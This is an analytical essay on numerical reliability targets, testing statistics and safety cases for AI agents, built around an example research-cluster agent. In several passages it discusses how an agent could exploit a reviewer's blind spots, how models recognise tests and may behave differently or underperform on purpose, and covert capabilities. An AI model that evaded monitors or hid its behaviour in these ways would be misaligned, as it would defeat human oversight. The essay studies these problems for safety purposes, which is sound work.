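Anthropic's counts contain a mild example. Testers missed 86.4% of the commands and the automated reviewer missed 11.0%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 0.864 × 0.110 = 9.5% of the commands, or about 100, but the actual number was 110. The difference looks small because the testers missed most commands anyway. But they were less likely to stop a command that the reviewer missed. They stopped only 5.2% of those commands, compared with 14.6% of the ones the reviewer stopped. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The most likely explanation is that some commands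 don't look dangerous to either a person or a model.

The error from multiplying gets bigger when the safeguards are better. Suppose the operators replace the person with a second automated reviewer that also misses 11% of dangerous commands. A simple model assumes that some share of each reviewer's misses has a cause that defeats both, while the rest are independent:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Commands both miss | Risk reduction |
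|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 83-fold |
| 10% | 2.1% | 48-fold |
| 50% | 5.8% | 17-fold |
| All | 11.0% | 9-fold |

Adding more reviewers would not solve the problem. If a tenth of the misses have a cause that makes every reviewer miss, 1.1% of dangerous commands will get past any number of reviewers, so the reduction can never exceed about 91-fold. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and conclude that multiplying their reliabilities is invalid. Two copies of one model could easily be closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

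A draft of IEC 61508 (IEC, 1997) sets strict conditions for treating safeguards as independent. The safeguards must work in totally different ways, use different types of equipment and be physically separate. They must not share critical services, such as a power supply, or procedures for operation, maintenance or testing. If they fail any of these conditions, engineers must treat them as dependent unless an analysis shows that they are independent enough.

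The cluster would have difficulty passing. The storage rule and the recovery folder work differently, but they may both depend on one storage system and one administrator. If she applies a faulty update, it could disable the rule and delete the folder at the same time. Moving the backups to a separate system with its own administrator would remove that common cause. The monitor and the automated reviewer have a similar weakness if both rely on one log. The FAA's examples of common causes include a sensor that supplies data to several systems.

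Engineers can try to estimate any dependence that remains. Part 6 of the standard (IEC, 2010) includes a method for common-cause failures in hardware, but nothing in it measures how often two language models misread the same command. To measure that, the operators would have to run both reviewers on the same test cases and count the cases both miss. Anthropic's experiment makes the same count possible for one reviewer and a person.

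### Thresholds for the most capable AI

Rules for the most capable AI models rarely contain a number like the cluster's. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the start of international work on thresholds to the 2024 Seoul summit, where 27 nations and the EU signed a ministerial statement and 16 developers signed safety commitments. Companies have since published frameworks that require them to act when a model reaches a capability threshold, for example by tightening information security or pausing deployment.

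A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls capability a proxy for risk. Capability can overstate or understate risk. For example, a very capable model with few users and strong safeguards may pose less risk than a weaker one that anybody can download and modify.

Some frameworks put a number on the severity of harm but not on its probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework sets its critical threshold at capabilities that present "a meaningful risk" of a new kind of threat. The evaluation gave it 10% for quantifying its risk tolerance because it stated no probabilities.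 One reader could take "meaningful" to mean a one-in-ten chance per year, and another a one-in-10,000 chance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* makes the same criticism of "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help a model might give someone making a biological weapon.

Many developers instead use marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk without it. The result depends on the baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers choose different ones. Suppose a company compares each model with its predecessor and accepts any increase of up to 10%. After ten releases, the risk could be 2.6 times the original level even though every release followed the rule.

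The same paper cites work by Koessler and colleagues (2024) and Caputo and colleagues (2025), among others, as a basis for firmer thresholds. These proposals use quantitative risk tiers and models of specific scenarios to decide which capabilities should trigger action. The method could resemble aviation's. Suppose a government tolerated a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 1,000 people. If five developers each had to control four routes to such an attack, splitting that risk equally would allow each route a 1-in-200,000 annual chance.

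A developer would then model one route. It might estimate one serious attempt a year, a 1-in-100 chance that the attacker gets past the model's safeguards, and a 1-in-50 chance that the attack then succeeds. The chance of a successful attack each year would be 1 in 5,000, which is 40 times the limit. The developer would have to make attackers 40 times less likely to get past the safeguards, withhold the capability, or show that an estimate was too pessimistic. These numbers are all invented for illustration. The number of attempts and the chance that an attack succeeds once past the safeguards would be the hardest to estimate from evidence.

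Practice lags behind these proposals. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still described existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capability. The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign is seeking clear and verifiable thresholds for universally unacceptable risks. The AI Act doesn't solve this problem, because providers of high-risk systems define their own thresholds.

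### Explicit choices and false precision

The best argument for a numerical reliability target is that a company that releases a model has already accepted some probability of harm, whether or not it has written one down. Once the company states that probability, outsiders can ask why it chose that figure and compare it with the risks they accept elsewhere. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, publishes a guide to tolerable risk for the general public. The guide treats clarity about risks, and about the limits within which to regulate them, as necessary in every industry, though the limits may differ.

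Numbers also show where protection is thin. The arithmetic shows that human and automated review leave a factor of 76 for access controls and backups to provide, which a list of the four safeguards would not show. Operators can also see from it that money would be better spent on improving backups than on adding another reviewer.

A calculation covers only the failures included in it. If a developer calculates a risk of 1 in 200,000 for the routes it has modelled but has overlooked another with a risk of 1 in 1,000, the calculated figure is almost irrelevant. Aviation has a partial answer in its service record: the FAA has kept the Concorde-era numbers because decades of use have shown that they work in combination with fail-safe design. Advanced AI has no comparable record, and each new model makes the existing record less relevant. Even in established industries, practitioners dispute how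 companies use risk targets, as in Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues' *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

A failure rate would be even less suited to describing a system that acts strategically. The automated reviewer's 11% miss rate is an average over commands that nobody selected to get past it. An agent that wanted to cause harm and could predict which commands the reviewer would miss could use only those. The reviewer would then stop none of the agent's attempts, even though its measured miss rate would still be 11%. IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malevolent actions when they analyse hazards, but an intention to do harm, whether a person's or an AI system's, would not be a random hardware fault.

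Numerical targets are most useful for harms that happen often enough to measure and whose causes don't adapt to the safeguards. For rarer and more severe harms, a number is still worth writing down, mainly because others can then criticize the assumptions behind it. But a low calculated probability should not be enough on its own to approve a system. Developers could also adopt aviation's rule against single points of failure, so that preventing a catastrophe never depends on one model behaving well or one reviewer noticing that it misbehaved.

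The cluster's operators can apply this caution by recalculating the allocation for an agent that knows the reviewers' weaknesses. The 9.6-fold reduction from review disappears, so boundaries and recovery have to supply the whole 730-fold reduction. The fixed rule's factor of five may disappear too, because the agent could choose harmful actions that the rule doesn't cover. Recovery would then have to undo all but one in 730 harmful actions, so the backups must be out of reach of the agent and any account it could obtain.

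## Testing whether a target is met

The cluster's operators have a target of one serious event in 3,650 nights, and they need evidence that the agent meets it. They could run the agent and count serious events, but with a target this strict the count will usually be zero. They therefore have to work out how strong the evidence is from a run of nights without a serious event.

### How long a clean record has to be

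Suppose the agent has the same probability *p* of causing a serious event every night, and no night affects the next. The chance of *n* clean nights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would give such a record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 nights without a failure, the operators could say with 95% confidence that the agent fails on at most about 3% of nights. To show with the same confidence that it fails on at most one night in 3,650, they would need about 3 × 3,650 = 10,950 nights without a failure, or 30 years for one agent.

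The 95% figure means that an agent that only just misses the target would produce a clean record this long about 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the agent is safe, because that chance also depends on what the operators had reason to believe beforehand.

Good agents can easily fail this test. One that is twice as safe as the target requires would get through 10,950 nights without an event only 22% of the time, and one that is ten times as safe would do so 74% of the time. The operators could instead plan a longer test that tolerates an event or two:

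| Serious events allowed | Nights needed | Years for one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,950 | 30 |
| 1 | 17,300 | 47 |
| 2 | 23,000 | 63 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they moved down a row after each event, a bad agent would get several chances to pass and the 95% would no longer hold.

Staging the dangerous moments is much quicker. The target allows the safeguards, including recovery, to fail on one in 730 of the agent's seriously harmful actions. By the same rule, the operators need 3 × 730 = 2,190 staged harmful actions without a failure, which a test system could run in days. Pan and colleagues list deliberate error injection among the ways to accelerate a reliability test. But the result applies only to harmful actions like the staged ones, and the agent's real mistakes may differ. The operators would also need to check how often the agent attempts something harmful.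 At the assumed rate, 100 nights would yield about 20 attempts, enough for a rough estimate.

### A thousand copies for 11 nights

The operators could also run 1,000 copies of the agent for 11 nights. That makes 11,000 agent-nights, slightly more than they need, but the calculation treats each one as an independent trial. If all the copies work on the same project over the same 11 nights, they share most of the conditions that could trigger a failure. Suppose the cluster installs a storage update every three months and the agent mishandles it. The agent could still pass with a perfect record because no update fell within the test.

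Failures can depend on small details. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. In a juggling-ball problem, about 82% of one model's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A tester who never used that fraction would have missed most of that model's failures, however many versions they ran. The three models in the study were small, and a stronger agent's failures may be less concentrated.

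Under a standard correction from survey statistics, *m* copies that share their conditions and whose outcomes have a correlation of *r* provide about as much evidence as *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent copies.

| Correlation between copies | Independent nights the test is worth | Highest failure rate it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,000 | 1 in 3,670 |
| 0.001 | 5,500 | 1 in 1,830 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1 in 330 |
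| 0.1 | 109 | 1 in 37 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 in 4 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice, yet it would waste nine-tenths of the test. The copies help only if the operators vary the projects, datasets, disk loads and faults so that the mix roughly matches what the agent will meet in real use.

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anybody can specify those proportions for a general agent, which may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. Classical reliability engineering relies on a known pattern of use, and without one, testers cannot draw a representative sample. A narrow operating boundary makes an agent easier to test as well as safer. The cluster agent's boundary, for example, confines it to one project's experiments with a fixed set of tools, so its pattern of use is easier to specify.

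### The arguments of 1993, and 275 million miles

Testing more copies at once isn't enough to show that a system meets the strictest targets, as Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is 340,000 years for one computer and still 340 years for 1,000 of them.

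Butler and Finelli also rejected two apparent ways around this. The first is to fix each fault that engineers find and project the improvement forward, which requires extrapolating far beyond the data. The second is to run several separately written programs and choose the output by vote. This helps enough only if the programs fail independently, and confirming that at such low failure rates takes as much testing as the original problem.

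Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), starting from what an observer should believe. Suppose she considers every failure rate equally plausible at first, then watches a system run for a time *t* without failing. Her chance that it survives a further time *s* should be

*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

If a system has run for ten years without a failure, an assessor judging from that record alone should give it only an even chance of ten more. To be 95% sure of one more year, she would need a record of 19 failure-free years. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a very simple design or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could be strong enough to support a failure target of one in a billion.

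The cluster's target is thousands of times less strict than aviation's, so these arguments don't rule out testing it. They apply fully to the catastrophic risks of the most capable models, where the tolerable rates are very low and testers can't stage a real catastrophe.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. Driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, 100 cars would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

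Driverless cars have since approached that distance. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. It was then adding about two million a week, which would bring it to around 250 million by December 2026 even if the fleet stopped growing. But people have died in at least two crashes involving its cars. Although other road users appear to have caused both, the national rate counts deaths regardless of fault. With two deaths, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 580 million.

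Less severe crashes happen often enough to show sooner whether a target is met. Waymo reports about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have on comparable roads, which is good evidence that its cars drive more safely. But the company has changed the software many times while collecting this data, so each version has driven only some of the miles.

### Five runs per task

Tests of AI agents are usually far smaller. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which is more than most testers do. They used 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, after dropping 24 others in which earlier researchers had found errors. If an agent succeeds in all five runs of a task, its true failure rate on that task could still be as high as 45%. If it succeeded in all 825 research runs, its failure rate could still be as high as about one in 275, and even that figure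 treats five attempts at one task as five different tasks. Tests of this size can compare agents and show how they fail, but they cannot show that an agent meets a target like the cluster's.

The comparison uses twelve metrics in four dimensions:

| Dimension | Metrics | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, similar mix of actions, similar order of actions, similar cost | Agents chose similar actions from run to run but in varying order, and costs varied widely |
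| Robustness | Accuracy with faulty tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions | Rewording separated the models most |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a Brier score that combines them | Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination did so only in customer service |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no rule broken, and severity when one is | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the commonest violation |

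Calibration means an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, so it succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination means it gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people decide which results to check.

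The outcome-consistency score, (2*p* − 1)², comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result. With a success rate of *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which can never exceed 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)²

A related measure is the chance of succeeding *k* times in a row, which is *p*ᵏ for a single task. Together they separate agents with identical accuracy:

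| | Always solves the same 60% of tasks | Has a 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| Five successes in a row | 60% | 8% |
| Ten successes in a row | 60% | 0.6% |

An operator could give the consistent agent only the tasks it always solves, but the erratic agent has no such tasks. Five runs per task also slightly overstate an erratic agent's consistency. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every run, its true consistency score would be 0, but its measured score would average 0.2 because some tasks would split four to one or five to zero by chance.

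The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, with safety treated separately as a hard constraint. Overall reliability rose slightly over 24 months, mostly because of gains in customer service, and barely improved on the research tasks.

A model that never fails is automatically consistent, so a sceptic might argue that reliability will follow from capability. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but think it has little bearing on current ones, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The sceptic's argument has more support than that, because under the consistency formula greater accuracy leaves less room for erratic results. An agent with an average success rate of 90% cannot have a true consistency score below 0.64, and at 99% it cannot score below 0.96. Recent models have also improved in calibration and rule-following.

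Capability would have to improve a great deal to meet a safety target by itself. An agent that succeeded 99% of the time could still fail on one night in a hundred. If every failure were serious, that would be 36 times as often as the cluster's target allows. Whether a failure is serious depends on what the agent does when it fails, which accuracy doesn't measure. Operators also give new models harder tasks, and this extra delegation may offset each gain in capability.

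### Success at different task lengths

The time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, is the length of task that a model has a given chance of completing. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortened the time horizon by a factor of more than five.

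METR's method assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Extending the line through GPT-5's two figures gives a rough idea of what stricter requirements would cost:

| Required success rate | Task length for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99% | about 30 seconds (extrapolated) |

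The last row goes far beyond what the data can support, but it shows why a headline figure at 50% is a poor guide to unattended work.

Newer models can complete much longer tasks than GPT-5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and often had to estimate how long a person would take on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original plot showed task lengths doubling every four months. If that pace had held, the 50% figure would have reached roughly 50 hours by November 2026. METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,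 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

Two statistical checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human completion times barely affected the doubling time, but that a systematic error in them could shift the estimated task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. The task length at which GPT-5 is estimated to succeed 80% of the time falls in that range, so a small change in its measured success rate would change the estimate a lot.

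The measure also suits some kinds of work better than others. The METR update included tasks that needed judgement, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reports. An agent that decides which experiment to run next may therefore do worse than its time horizon on coding tasks would suggest. The bigger problem for the cluster is that a time horizon counts all failures alike, whether an agent gives up on an eight-hour job and leaves a message or deletes another team's results halfway through.

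### Forecasting failures too rare to see

If the failures that matter are too rare to observe, testers can look for near misses and extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query may produce 100 harmless replies and still have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful one. The method uses the ten highest probabilities among the test queries to project how the maximum will grow as users send more queries.

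Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10⁻³. Ten times as many queries have reduced the exponent from 4 to 3, a fall of a quarter. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase reduces it by the same proportion:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
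| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | about 1 in 180 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | about 1 in 50 (forecast) |

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the worst flood in a century. It holds only if the sample reaches far enough into the tail for the pattern to be stable, and if the queries after release resemble those in the test. Because the fit uses ten points, one unusual query can shift the whole forecast.

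Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances, comparing it with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the queries. The table converts their average errors into factors:

| Quantity forecast | Typical error | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
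| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The averages include some very large errors. Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of misuse forecasts were that close when the method projected from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem will probably appear after release, but too rough to show that a system meets a numerical target. With a 20-fold error, an event forecast to happen once in ten years could happen twice a year.

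The longest forecasts covered a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kind of query changes, and an attacker who adapts to the model would change it deliberately. The amount of computation required is another obstacle for agents. For a fixed piece of text, operators can calculate the elicitation probability from the model's own word probabilities with almost no extra computation, but for a night of 2,000 actions, they would have to replay the same night thousands of times.

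Later work mostly tries to measure rare failures with fewer runs. Kim and colleagues calculate that ordinary sampling takes ten million runs to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value. Their alternative finds the inputs on which a model tends to fail, tests those more heavily and then corrects the estimate for the extra testing. It needed up to 156 times fewer runs. Using it, they found that models with more than 99.9% accuracy differed by up to a factor of 2.4 in how often they failed. But the search needs some failures to start from, and if the first rounds contain none, it continues sampling evenly.

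*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead alters the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, samples harmful replies from that version, and reweights them by how likely the original model is to give the same replies. If the unsafe version gives a harmful reply one time in ten, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to give that reply, the estimate for the original is one in 100,000. A few hundred samples might then give as good an estimate as several hundred thousand from the original model.

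*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) fits curves to the severity of language models' errors, but states that the fit is not a calibrated way to extrapolate and gives expected error counts directly from the test results. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes agents so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. That could make a test more informative, but an agent whose failures are predictable does not necessarily fail less often, so operators would still have to check how often the agent fails.

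### When conditions change

All these methods assume that the test resembles later use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this assumption held at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, they measured the same 20 kinds in real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

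When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release, the simulation predicted the direction 84% of the time. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates hardly changed.

The least accurate prediction was for a model's habit of using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

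Most of the error came from differences between the test system and the live product rather than from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the set-ups had been identical. This is encouraging because a developer can fix a set-up more easily than it can predict its users. But rates also drifted while a single model was in service, typically by more than they changed between models. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this drift. A simulation of one million conversations would also have only about a 10% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in ten million.

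### When the model recognises the test

A clean record is weaker evidence if the model behaves well because it has recognised a test. Many tests are easy to spot. Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every set of traditional tests correctly, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to account for most of this.

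Models also reason about being tested without being prompted to. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was being evaluated in 1.2% of samples from one group of alignment tests and 26.8% from another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. These figures count only suspicions the model wrote out in its reasoning, and such counts may become less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

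A test could provide much weaker evidence about an agent's ordinary behaviour if the agent recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test runs without a failure. By the rule above, its failure rate is at most about 0.3%. If it recognised 90% of the runs as tests and might have behaved differently otherwise, only 100 runs provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the limit rises to about 3%. This is the pessimistic case, because an agent can suspect a test and still act as it normally would.

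It is much less clear how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that a judging model found internal signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether these choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of test awareness.

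More realistic tests are a partial remedy. In the simulated ChatGPT conversations, signs of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. Agents are harder to test this way because their tools depend on the state of real systems, and letting an untested model act on those systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions from OpenAI's staff. They gave this model the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a model was then shown a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

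The cluster's operators could replay their own recorded nights in the same way, with no risk to anyone's files. A replay becomes less faithful once the new agent acts differently from the old one, which it probably will over 2,000 actions. Recorded nights also contain only conditions the cluster has already met. The operators should therefore add staged faults, such as a full disk or a failed login, and make these tests look as much like an ordinary night as they can.

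## Safety cases and the renewal of evidence

No single test can show that the cluster agent meets its target. Logs show how often it attempts something harmful, staged actions measure how often the safeguards fail, and a nightly script checks the boundary. A safety case is a written argument, which here must explain why these results together support a limit of one serious event in 3,650 nights. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, healthcare and other industries later adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

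### A safety case for the cluster

A safety case starts with a claim about an outcome. The definition in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) covers "the system is safe enough" but not "the system was tested with the best techniques". Whoever writes the case also states the operating conditions, then breaks the claim into sub-claims specific enough for evidence to support directly. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) also records the assumptions behind each step and the known doubts, called defeaters.

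The cluster's main claim is that the agent causes at most one serious event in 3,650 nights, on average. The conditions are the current model, instructions and tools, with about 2,000 actions a night inside the written boundary. Four sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts at most 0.2 seriously harmful actions a night | About 20 attempts in 100 nights of logs | The monitor may have missed some |
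| The engineer and the automated reviewer together miss at most 10.4% | Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers | Those were other people, judging clearly dangerous commands |
| The storage rule blocks 80% of the rest | The nightly script | The script tests whether the rule works, not how many harmful actions it covers |
| Recovery undoes all but 6.6% of what remains | Trial restores from backup | Nobody can recover data that has become public |

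Multiplying the figures gives 0.2 × 0.104 × 0.2 × 0.066, or about one event in 3,650 nights. This step assumes that the safeguards fail independently and that the table covers every kind of serious event.

The review sub-claim is the weakest. If the cluster agent's harmful actions resembled the ambiguous ones that Ji and colleagues tested, the automated reviewer would miss 81% of them. If the engineer caught none of the missed actions, a serious event would occur about once every 470 nights, nearly eight times as often as the target allows. The operators therefore need to test both the automated reviewer and the engineer on commands from their own cluster.

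It is also doubtful that the rule and the recovery folder fail independently. If a faulty storage update disabled both for a week once a year, the agent would attempt about 1.4 seriously harmful actions in that week, and 10.4% of them would get past review. That would add 0.15 serious events a year, which exceeds the target maximum of 0.1. But the nightly script would find the fault before the agent next started work, which cuts the figure to about 0.02 at most. The operators should list the update as a known doubt and cite the script as the answer to it.

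### Inability, safeguards and trust

Goemans and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote their safety case template for the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It divides attacks into familiar and new kinds. For familiar attacks, the developer picks the easiest ways to cause serious harm, such as an amateur looking for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Testers then choose exercises that need the same skills and measure whether the model raises the amateur to the level of a security apprentice. A model that can't help with the easiest attacks probably can't help with harder ones. These tests can't cover new kinds of attack, so the developer needs monitoring, a procedure for revising the case and a way to take the model offline quickly.

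This argument could fail in several ways. A company that wants to release the model has a reason to choose exercises that the model does badly on. Testers may also miss some of what the model can do, or the model may underperform on purpose.

The template uses an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues distinguish this from arguments based on control and trustworthiness:

| Argument | What the developer has to show | What could undermine it |
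|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't do the harm, even without safeguards | Weak testing, or a model that hides its ability |
| Control | The model can't do the harm with its safeguards in place | A missing safeguard, or a way around one |
| Trustworthiness | The model could do the harm but consistently behaves well | A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test |

The cluster's case is mostly a control argument, because three of its four sub-claims concern safeguards. In 2024, developers of the most capable models relied largely on inability arguments, which claim that a model isn't capable of causing serious harm. This is the simplest kind of argument, but it gets harder to make as models improve. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its models may significantly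 help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons.

Company reports now combine the three arguments. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that a model's misaligned actions, those that conflict with its developers' intentions, could lead to catastrophe. METR reviewed the pilot and agreed that the risk was low. It counted nine routes to catastrophe, including hidden weaknesses in code that would help future models.

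Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its misalignment section around eight claims. One, an inability claim, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to misbehave without anyone noticing. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist undetected. If it did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The case therefore depends heavily on the claim about covert capabilities, since good test results are much weaker evidence if a model can hide its behaviour. Anthropic lists this dependence among the section's limitations.

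### Confidence in the argument

A safety case can contain two probabilities. One is the risk the author claims, such as one event in 3,650 nights. The other is how confident a reader should be that the argument for that figure is right.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a seven-part fragment of the AISI template. They calculated that a reader would need 99.3% confidence in every part to have 95% confidence in the fragment's conclusion, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubt that anybody could be this confident in judgements about future events, and a full case has many more parts.

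The cluster's safety case rests on four sub-claims and two assumptions. If the operators have 90% confidence in each of the six and the doubts are independent, their confidence in the conclusion is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If the doubts may be related, the operators can add the six 10% doubts instead, which leaves at least 40% confidence. They could raise their confidence by supporting a weak sub-claim in two different ways. If two tests of the reviewers each had a 10% chance of being misleading, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both were misleading would be 1%.

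Confidence matters most for rare catastrophes. In the earlier example, a developer calculated a risk of 1 in 200,000 but had overlooked a route with a risk of 1 in 1,000. Even a 5% chance of such an oversight adds 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000, to the total risk, which is ten times the calculated risk. Reducing the calculated risk to 1 in 1,000,000 would barely lower the total.

The inputs are hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models as a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but doesn't make them accurate. They still found the exercise useful because it can improve the case, for example by showing which doubts to investigate first.

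In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised its rating for misalignment to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web adds that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. This was reasonable, because surprising incidents are a reason to trust an argument less even if nobody has found a faulty step in it. But because Anthropic gives its ratings in words rather than numbers, outsiders can't tell how much its assessment changed.

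### Finding the flaws

An author who sets out to show that a system is safe has a reason to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Feakins and colleagues discuss a criticism by Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Safety engineers similarly worry about "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a formality for approving a decision somebody has already made.

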